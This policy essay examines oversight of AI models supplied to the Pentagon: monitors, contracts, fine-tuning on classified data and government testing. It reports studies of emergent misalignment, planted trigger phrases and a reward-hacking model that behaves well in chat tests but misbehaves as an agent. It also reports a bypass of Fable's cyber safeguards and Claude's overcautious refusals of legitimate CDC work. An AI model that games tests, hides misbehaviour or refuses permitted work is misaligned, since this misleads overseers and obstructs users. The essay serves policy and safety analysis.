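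Claude Gov's monitor does not let Anthropic see whether its limits are being followed on a classified network, because the company cannot read the monitor's risk scores. An official with access to the scores might still use them to find suspicious patterns, but Anthropic would not know whether anyone had looked or what they had found.

The same lack of access limits how a developer can respond to flaws found after delivery. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it runs itself, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model that day. If the model is on a classified network, the developer can only warn the Pentagon, and the flaw remains until officials restrict or replace the model. A developer can therefore keep a promise to test a model before delivery, but it depends on the government to monitor for misuse afterwards.

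### What the developer still controls

Anthropic tried to reassure the appeals court by saying that it can influence the models the Pentagon uses "only prior to operational deployment". Two of the three judges saw that influence as the problem, because the Pentagon needs updated models and Anthropic trains each new version. They wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

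The judges have a point. A military that kept the same model for two years would fall far behind one that did not.

Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over when a new model is deployed and its ability to test the model first. She also observed that many companies selling software to the military could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much the Pentagon's control over deployment should reassure it.

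Whether a developer can see or enforce its limits depends partly on how much testing can reveal about models that government lawyers called "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In May, the appeals judges pressed both sides on whether this "black box" quality justified the designation, Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported.

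If a new version of Claude wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests to plan a supply route, testers who try 300 such requests have about a 74% chance of seeing no refusals. If they try 3,000, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%. The Pentagon can therefore find common refusals with few tests, but it needs many more to find rare ones. This calculation assumes that refusals occur at random. If the model refuses only in a situation that the testers never imitate, running more of the same tests will not reveal the problem.

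That weakness matters less for a developer that is openly trying to enforce its usage policy. Such a developer would want the model to refuse every prohibited request, so testers who tried a few would quickly notice. Only a saboteur would want refusals that were hard to find. Testing is therefore a reasonably good way to check whether Anthropic has trained its two limits into the next Claude, but a poor way to check whether Anthropic is lying.

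### The refusals at the health agency

The best-documented case of Claude obstructing government work is a 2025 incident, unrelated to war, in which commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Lin's account of the incident does not quote the prompts. Public health scientists have to ask about dangerous germs, and a plausible explanation is that their questions conflicted with Claude's training not to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude also has separate safeguards that can intervene in real time, which may have contributed.

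Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved" in its emails with the Pentagon. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

The government's lawyers raised the incident repeatedly. It is very weak evidence of sabotage, since the agency was using a model that Anthropic had built for the general public. It is better evidence for the more modest complaint that a well-meant refusal can stop officials from doing legitimate work.

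It also shows how difficult it would be to enforce Anthropic's two limits through training. A model usually has only the information it is given. It cannot check that the person asking about a virus works for the CDC, and it may be unable to tell whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or foreigners. It also cannot verify that an officer will review a target before a drone fires. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse anything that looked like mass surveillance, the model would probably refuse much of the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic allows.

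A trained refusal is the only one of Anthropic's restrictions that still works by itself once the model is on a classified network, but it is too imprecise to make the distinction the company wanted. A contract can state that distinction in a sentence, but it depends on someone complying with it.

Mistakes would also last longer on a classified network. Anthropic could fix the CDC's problem because the company found out about it and could discuss it with the people involved. A military user whose prompts were secret might be able to describe a problem to the company only vaguely. If changing the model's instructions did not help, the user would have to wait for a new model.

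### One request under three arrangements

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon is only one possibility. A defence agency could buy a year of phone location records for a large American city, and an analyst could ask a model to identify each phone's owner and write a file on everyone who attended a protest. The agency's lawyers might decide this is lawful even though the developer's contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans.

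If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the request passes through its systems. The model may refuse, or a monitor may flag the request, and the developer can then warn the agency or suspend its account. Monitors miss some violations and flag some innocent work, but the developer has a fair chance of learning that the agency has broken the contract, and it can act without anyone's permission. An agency would be reluctant to send secrets through a service that the developer can monitor, and Michael's fear that a company might cut off the model in the middle of an operation would be justified.

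The second possibility is a cloud reserved for the government, where a few of the developer's employees with security clearances help to run the model. They might notice the analyst's request if their job includes reading the logs. They could refuse to help, or complain to the agency's lawyers or its inspector general, an internal watchdog. They could stop the work only if the agency had given them the power to do so. They could not lawfully describe a secret programme to the public or to colleagues without clearances, so the developer's chief executive might keep assuring people that the limit was working while one of the company's engineers knew it was not.

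The Pentagon and Anthropic have already argued over this arrangement. In a declaration filed in the appeals court, Michael listed ways in which Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and the Pentagon's side pointed to cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that such engineers would get access only from the Pentagon, "solely to do the Department's bidding" and under its supervision. That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it also means the engineers would be of little use in enforcing Anthropic's policy.

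A technical safeguard inside the government's cloud has a similar weakness if the customer controls it. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for their February deal. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal message that The Information published. He was not a neutral judge, because he wrote the message hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, and OpenAI was taking over the work. To judge whether any such layer provides real protection, an outsider would need to know who can change its settings and who finds out when it detects something.

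In the third arrangement, the developer hands over the weights and has no further role. Only people on the government's side can notice the analyst's request. The model may still refuse it, but an agency free to retrain the model may be able to remove that refusal. The prohibition remains in the contract, and the developer could sue the agency for breaking it, but it would first have to learn of the breach, probably from a leak.

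| Arrangement | Who could notice | Who could stop it | Which promise survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the service | The developer and the agency | Either of them; the model, if it refuses | The usage policy, which the developer can enforce |
| Government cloud with cleared developer staff | The agency, and perhaps the cleared staff | The agency; the staff, if it lets them; the model, if it refuses | The usage policy as a contract term, which cleared staff may be able to check but not discuss |
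| Full handover of the weights | The agency | The agency; the model, if it refuses and nobody has retrained it | Promises about training and testing before delivery; the usage policy only on trust |

Anthropic had almost as little power over Claude Gov as it would have had after a full handover. But a contract can let a customer run a copy of a model without letting it retrain that copy. If the Pentagon could not retrain Claude, any refusals Anthropic had trained into it would have lasted until the next version.

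The contractors between Anthropic and the Pentagon could provide some oversight. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work and, unlike Anthropic, were involved in that work. A contractor might therefore notice a breach and be legally bound to prevent it, but it would be reluctant to report its most important customer to one of its suppliers.

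### Credible promises and reasonable fears

A developer's promise that nobody will use its model for mass surveillance is more credible if the developer keeps more control over the model, but that control also gives the Pentagon more reason to fear interference.

In court, Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it might sabotage Claude was that it "does not have the ability to enforce the usage policy" on the Pentagon's systems. To persuade the judges that it was harmless, the company had to explain in a public filing that its two limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. A live monitor that could block requests would have protected the public better, but Michael would then have been right to warn that a company could disable the model during a battle.

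Anthropic offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. It gave up little by doing so, because it had no such power over a deployed model, and the offer could not reassure officials who were worried about the next version. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

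Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought this endangered any supplier that sets its own limits. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes her warning with approval. If Henderson is right, a developer that wants to keep its government business has a reason to set no limits or to make them unenforceable.

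A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model could ask the contractor, but Michael objected when he believed Anthropic had done so after the Maduro raid. The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to keep operations secret from a supplier. But if it treats such questions as a threat, the developer has no acceptable way to find out whether the military is respecting the developer's limits.

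The conflict is less severe if one party can see how the military uses the model and another has the power to stop it. The Pentagon mainly fears that a company will stop or change the model during an operation. For the promised limits to be credible, someone independent of the model's users has to be able to see what they do with it, but that person does not need the power to stop the model. An inspector with a clearance could read a protected log of requests, including Claude Gov's risk scores, and report breaches to officials who can act. The inspector would need to be independent of the agency, which would have an obvious reason to restrict access to prompts because they can reveal military plans.

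Anthropic's suggestions to the appeals court dealt mainly with the Pentagon's fear. They included acceptance criteria, which a model must meet before the Pentagon takes delivery, and operational controls for particular uses. The Pentagon could, for example, reject any new version of Claude that refused too many requests in an agreed set of tests. This would protect the Pentagon against an unwelcome change in training without requiring it to trust Anthropic, but it would give Anthropic no information about how the Pentagon used the model after accepting it.

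## Whether training on classified data weakens a model's safeguards

Acceptance tests measure how a model behaves when it is delivered to the Pentagon. Training it on classified reports afterward changes its weights, so those tests no longer cover the version in use. Experiments with other kinds of data suggest that the retrained model could repeat classified information to people who aren't cleared to read it. It could also lose some of the caution its developer trained into it.

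### Reading secrets and learning them

A model can use classified documents without being trained on them. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq and wants the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library of documents she is cleared to read and passes the relevant extracts to a commercial model, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems erase the question and answer when the session ends. If the analyst asks about Chinese weapons, the answer will contain no secrets, because her library has no reports on the subject.

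The library controls who sees what, so an administrator can add or remove a document without changing the model. Training the model on the documents removes that control. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window", meaning the agency could no longer give people only the secrets they need for their work. Raymond's company prepares documents for look-up systems, so he has a commercial reason to prefer them. But he is right about the technical problem, because an ordinary model's weights do not record which user may know which fact.

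### The plan of March 2026 and what followed

MIT Technology Review reported the Pentagon's plan, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data centre on a copy of the developer's model, and even company staff with clearance would see the data only rarely. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

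The planned trials on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would help officials decide whether the training is useful, but they would not show how classified data affects the model's safeguards, because they take place before the model is trained on any.

As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor any developer appears to have announced that training on classified data had begun. But the Pentagon has acquired models that would be easier to train. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will supply AI for classified networks, including the chip maker Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Both specialise in open models, which customers can alter themselves. To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work* explains that most leading models are closed, which limits how far customers can adapt them.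 Reflection had not released a model when it signed.

Reflection has made a similar arrangement with the US Department of Energy. It will provide models that the department can customise for its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The agreement covers research projects at the national laboratories, and the announcement is not evidence that anyone is training a model on classified data.

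The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are also ambiguous about whether models would be trained on classified data. They provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on operations and threats. A developer could use a briefing to decide what to improve in its next model without training it on any classified documents.

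### How much a model can repeat

Language models mostly learn general patterns, but they also store some text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict a string only by storing it. The models had up to 1.5 billion weights and stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

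If that figure also applies to larger models, a model with 70 billion weights could store about 30 gigabytes. A million pages of plain text take up about 3 gigabytes, at 3,000 characters a page. A large secret archive could therefore fit, although earlier training would already have filled much of that space.

How much of a text a model can later reproduce varies widely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models short passages from books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. It had memorised far less of most other books.

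Commercial products can also reproduce long texts, even though their developers try to prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover the same novel from four of them. They obtained 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 yielded only 4% before it refused to continue. They used a different procedure for each model, so the percentages are not a fair ranking, but GPT-4.1's refusal suggests that safeguards can help stop models reproducing memorised text. If training on classified data weakened a model's refusals, it could also make the leaks worse.

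A model may have seen a famous novel in thousands of copies and quotations, while an intelligence report might appear in its training data only once. But the report's text could also be repeated, because agencies quote each other's reports and developers often make several passes over a small dataset when fine-tuning. Nobody has published measurements for classified data, and the results for novels could overstate or understate what those measurements would show.

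They also count only passages that closely match the original, so they could miss a leaked informant's name. The name may be only two words long, and a model could reveal it in a sentence that appears in no report.

Even rare disclosures would add up. If 10,000 analysts each asked a model 20 questions a day, and one answer in 100,000 contained a secret that the reader should not see, there would be about two disclosures a day. Most would be accidents, but a disloyal employee could try to extract secrets by asking many questions, and would need clearance only to use the model.

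The safest rule would be to give the model the same classification as the most sensitive document in its training data, and to let only people cleared for all of that data use it. That would protect the secrets but exclude many of the people the model was meant to help. The Pentagon could instead train a separate model for each group of users, but this would cost more and leave less data for each model.

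In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained parts of a model separately on different owners' data and then combined them. An operator can leave out any part, and the model then answers without that owner's data. The combined model performed 41% better on average than a model trained only on public data. An agency could perhaps switch parts on and off according to each user's clearance, but it would have to sort its secrets correctly before training.

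Google tried another method in *VaultGemma* (2025), adding mathematical noise during training to limit how much the model could learn from any one sequence of text. When its researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages, they detected no memorisation. But the noise reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The limit also applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, so a fact repeated across 50 reports would have much less protection.

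Removing a secret after training is harder still. An agency may discover that it included a report by mistake, or that an informant's safety now depends on fewer people knowing about them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested techniques meant to make a model forget facts. After they retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts, it recovered 88% of the accuracy it had on the others before unlearning. An agency could delete a report from a look-up system, but to remove it from a trained model, it may have to return to an older copy and train again.

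### What further training does to refusals

Near the end of training, a developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Later fine-tuning adjusts the same weights for another purpose and includes no protection for the refusals unless someone adds it.

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then complied with harmful requests far more often than before, even though nobody had tried to make them less safe.

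Fine-tuning on narrow data can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, they classed about a fifth of the model's answers as misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

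| Model | Further training | Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests the model helped with | Under 1% | About 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary instructions | Harmful requests the model helped with | About 6% | About 32% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, given without warning | Misaligned answers to eight questions | 0% | About 20% |
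| GPT-4o | The same code, requested for a security class | Misaligned answers to eight questions | 0% | About 0% |

The last row is the most useful for the Pentagon. Its examples contained the same code, but the user had openly asked for insecure code to use in teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. What the model learned apparently depended on whether the examples showed it deceiving someone.

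Most military documents resemble the teaching examples more than the deceptive ones, because an officer who drafts a strike plan for a commander is doing what the commander asked. Training on such plans may therefore not make a model malicious in general, but it could make the model more willing to plan strikes for anyone who asked. Records of deception operations or covert influence campaigns would be more worrying, because they contain many examples of misleading people successfully. These inferences come from experiments on computer code, and only an experiment on military data could confirm them.

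The models in the table are also old. Developers have since changed how they train models, so a 2026 model's safeguards might weaken more or less than theirs did. The percentages are a reason to test for this damage, but they don't reliably predict its size.

One kind of safeguard, removing dangerous text from the original training data, survives further training much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. This method could protect against some misuse even after the Pentagon had altered a developer's model. But if a secret archive contains a lot of material on biological weapons, training on it might eventually supply the missing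 knowledge. Even without that training, the models could use such material when someone put it in a prompt.

The Pentagon may not want to keep every refusal. Commercial Claude refused legitimate questions from public health officials, and a military planner has more reason than most people to ask about explosives. The request for "minimal refusal rates" in the draft contract that The Intercept obtained suggests that some officials would consider fewer refusals an improvement. But fine-tuning does not reliably remove only the unwanted refusals. A model that has become more likely to discuss explosives may also be more likely to invent a source, or to continue a task after an officer has told it to stop.

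### Tests and repairs

Repairing a fine-tuned model can take little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took models that narrow training had made misaligned and trained them further on harmless examples. A few hundred examples were enough to restore good behaviour on their tests.

Another option is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data from the start. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that a few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made models substantially safer. Models trained on too many began refusing harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. A developer and the Pentagon could easily disagree about how many to add.

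Both repairs need tests to show whether they have worked. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. A military that tested a repaired model only by chatting with it could wrongly conclude that the model was safe to use as an agent that searches intelligence databases by itself.

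A test of refusals can miss other damage. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so an examiner who checked only for refusals might have considered it safe. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. About half of its answers were misaligned with the phrase, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 without it. They planted the phrase deliberately, and ordinary military data probably contains no trigger as clear-cut. But a model could associate bad behaviour with some feature of secret documents, such as a classification marking, that unclassified tests would lack.

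Safety test results from one retrained model may not apply to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up could produce quite different safety scores. If the Pentagon retrained a model every month on new intelligence, it would need to test every version.

Examiners can learn more if they have the weights. The OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside their models that helped predict whether a model would become misaligned. Someone who only sends prompts and reads the answers cannot look for it. Access to weights was already in question in DefenseScoop's coverage of the 2025 contracts. Shanahan, a critic, told the publication that officials should have said whether the companies had supplied their raw weights, and that the Pentagon would work closely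 with the companies to understand how they tested their models.

Tests after fine-tuning are therefore worth doing, and repairs often work, but the tests and repairs both have to resemble the model's real tasks. Some of the most realistic tests for a model trained on classified data will also be classified.

### What the training might gain

Better military models could prevent some deaths. Engadget suggests that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. A model trained on thousands of radar images, with analysts' corrections, might be less likely to mistake a bus for a missile launcher. If the military is going to use a model to identify targets regardless, withholding classified data from its training does not protect the people near those targets.

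This is a good argument for teaching a model skills, such as reading unusual images or understanding military abbreviations. It is a weaker argument for teaching it facts, especially ones that change. If a barracks becomes a school, an agency can correct a document in its library that afternoon, but a model trained on the old information may still identify the building as a barracks.

Two experiments support this distinction. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) found that letting models look up new knowledge consistently worked better than simply training them on the text. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and invented more answers as they learned them. Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, but the Pentagon should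 still have to show that training works better than a good look-up system before it accepts the extra risk.

Training on secret data would not fix some of the military's frustrations with its AI, because they have little to do with what the models know. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email.

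Supporters also have a strong answer to concerns about the public. The Pentagon would train a separate copy, so the weights behind the public version of ChatGPT would not change. The public model would not contain the secrets, and its refusals would be as strong as before. The danger would remain for the military's users and the people affected by their decisions, including civilians whom the altered model wrongly identifies as targets.

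### Who answers for the altered model

A developer's promises mostly concern the model it delivers. If a company tests a model and the Pentagon then changes its weights, the change doesn't directly conflict with the company's promise to test before release, but nobody can rely on the results for the model that soldiers use. Someone with the right skills and clearance could restore that assurance by testing the new version.

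Public accounts of the plan to train models on classified data do not identify who would test a retrained model's safeguards. The officials who test ordinary deployments could do it, but they would be checking their own department's project, and they would often know less than the developer about how the original model behaved. The developer's staff would know more about the model, but they could not judge a dangerous answer about a secret weapon unless they were allowed to read it.

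OpenAI has made the most specific promises about access. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company runs its own safety systems in the cloud, that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", and that it is not supplying "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models". These promises would be valuable if the researchers could examine a retrained model, compare it with the original and delay its use.

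However, the statement does not say that they could, and it does not clearly cover fine-tuning by the Pentagon. A model that received safety training and was later trained on classified data is not a "non-safety trained" model, even if the later training undid much of the safety training. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising to repeat its safety tests after any change to the weights.

OpenAI's contract may already deal with this. The Intercept reported that the version dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

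Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and called for independent assessment. The Pentagon has the same conflict if it wants the altered model to succeed. An independent examiner would need a security clearance, access to both versions of the model and permission to report bad results to someone outside the project.

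The developers' frontier safety frameworks differ on whether a new assessment is necessary. Anthropic's public reports need not cover a model supplied only to the Pentagon, and a retrained copy would differ even more from the models they do cover. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to significant changes in how the company deploys a model if those changes make earlier assessments unreliable, and it gives enabling fine-tuning as an example. On a natural reading, OpenAI would have to reassess a model before letting the Pentagon train it on classified data. But this duty applies to the decision to allow the training, and it is less clear that OpenAI must assess every version the Pentagon then produces.

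The developer of an open model may have no say in whether it is retrained on classified data. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promotes the company's Nemotron models to government agencies partly because customers can keep control of the weights and their own data on isolated networks. The Pentagon could retrain such a model without asking NVIDIA, and would have to find its own examiners to test the safeguards. A developer of closed models that insisted on strict tests might therefore lose the work to a competitor that offers open ones.

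The Pentagon's ownership of the data also doesn't settle who would own the altered weights, which combine the developer's work with government secrets. If the developer owned them, it might be able to forbid further training or require the Pentagon to delete them when the contract ended. But it could not take them back to its own laboratory or let uncleared staff examine them, because they might contain the secrets. If the Pentagon owned them, it could keep altering the model for years. In either case, the developer could check its safeguards only by sending cleared staff into the Pentagon's data centre, with the Pentagon's permission.

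## Whether government inspection of models and training data helps or harms safety

When a government asks to test a model, it may only be asking the developer to keep a promise. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test new models before release. About a year later OpenAI and Anthropic became the first to let the Commerce Department's testing office examine their models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

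Anthropic credits CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, with work that "materially improved the security of our systems". The company has reasons to flatter officials who test its products, but its statement also implies that its security needed improving, which few companies volunteer. Government testing can therefore help, but whether a particular inspection does depends on what the inspector sees and what else the government wants from the company.

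### What an inspector can ask for

The table runs from the least to the most intrusive request.

| What the inspector gets | What it can reveal about safety | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of the training corpus | The main sources, and whether the developer trained on users' data | Little beyond hints for competitors |
| Confidential documents | How the developer filtered its data, and what its own tests found | Trade secrets, and a record of the model's weaknesses |
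| Test access | What the model does and, with safeguards off, what it is able to do | News of an unreleased product, and time |
| The training corpus itself | Whether dangerous text is in it | Personal data, and one of the developer's most valuable secrets |
| The weights | Hidden abilities, and signs of misbehaviour inside the model | The whole product, which a thief could copy and alter |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks them to name the large public datasets they used and the internet domains from which they collected the most material (the top 10% for large companies). A reader could learn that a developer had collected posts from a hacking forum, but not which posts it removed before training. The summary is most useful to authors and publishers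 who want to know whether a company used their work.

Confidential documents contain much more, but the inspector has to trust that the developer wrote them honestly. They are also worth stealing, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would save an attacker a lot of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems could become a target if sensitive details about models are collected in them.

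Testing a model lets the government rely less on the developer's word. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models with some safeguards reduced or removed, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). If a model refuses to write an attack on a power grid, testers cannot tell whether it could have written one, and a criminal who got around the refusal could use that ability. The model can stay on the developer's computers during testing, so this access carries little risk of theft.

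Training data could reveal things that testing a model misses. For example, an inspector could check whether a developer had really removed text about biological threats, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did in their experiments. The data is too large for people to read in full. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, and 1,000 people each reading 100,000 words a day would need about 300 years to finish. But a small model that costs $1 per million tokens could read the same data for about $15 million, so a government could afford a thorough search.

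Training data can also contain the names, posts and photographs of millions of people. A government that took a copy for safety checks would acquire a large archive about its own citizens, which is close to what Anthropic's surveillance limit was meant to prevent. Inspectors could avoid this by running their searches on the developer's computers and taking only the results.

Inspectors who had the weights could look for the internal patterns that helped OpenAI's researchers predict misalignment, and could train the model further to bring out abilities it does not normally show. A thief who copied the weights from a government computer could also train the model to stop refusing requests. Developers' frontier safety frameworks usually include measures against theft of the weights, so handing over a copy would weaken a commitment the developer could otherwise keep on its own. But the Pentagon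 and its contractors already hold copies of Claude, and letting inspectors study one of those would add less risk than sending copies to several more agencies.

Officials do not always learn more from more intrusive access. To find out whether a model will help someone break into a bank, they would learn more by prompting it than by reading its training data. For most such questions, letting officials test the model with its safeguards off is the best arrangement for both the government and the developer.

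### Users' conversations

Some developers train new models on what people typed into earlier ones. An investigator with a valid legal demand can also obtain the conversations a company keeps for this purpose. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of such demands among technology companies and rights groups, in which Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at CDT, pointed out that what a company can disclose depends on what it has kept and whether it can link the data to a particular user.

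In an American child-safety case, a ChatGPT user shared some of his prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer, and the government then sought to use those prompts to identify him. Abdalla considers the government's demand appropriately narrow but warns that officials could misuse the technique, for example by asking for the name of everyone who had asked a chatbot about a planned protest.

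A promise to delete conversations protects users better than a promise to resist improper demands, because a company that resists can lose in court but cannot hand over conversations it has deleted. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they allowed it to train on them, and for 30 days if they did not. The government therefore has up to about 60 times as long to obtain a chat with a warrant if the user has agreed to training.

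Keeping users' conversations can also help safety. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The retained data helps the company catch attackers, but it also increases the amount of data that governments can demand.

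A court can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump nearly decided against a formal testing system. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony, saying that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

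On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A developer can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help officials choose those partners. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence, and any power to compel a developer would have to come from another law, such as the Defense Production Act.

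The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the order covers. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could therefore fall outside the order, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

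Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Officials say Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos, and one official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic said officials asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details.

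Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the more detailed account. The company tried the same task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all of them could write the same exploit. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, and Amazon will not discuss the details. But Anthropic named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and the officials have published nothing comparable.

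The episode slightly improved the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Users lost access to both models for up to 19 days, including people who were using them to find and fix vulnerabilities. Officials might argue that Anthropic would not have acted without the order, but the company denies that it ever refused to fix a problem.

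The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had met the expectations of a voluntary system but still lost its product three days after release. Other developers could conclude that cooperating with government testing may not protect their products. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what developers gain by submitting their models.

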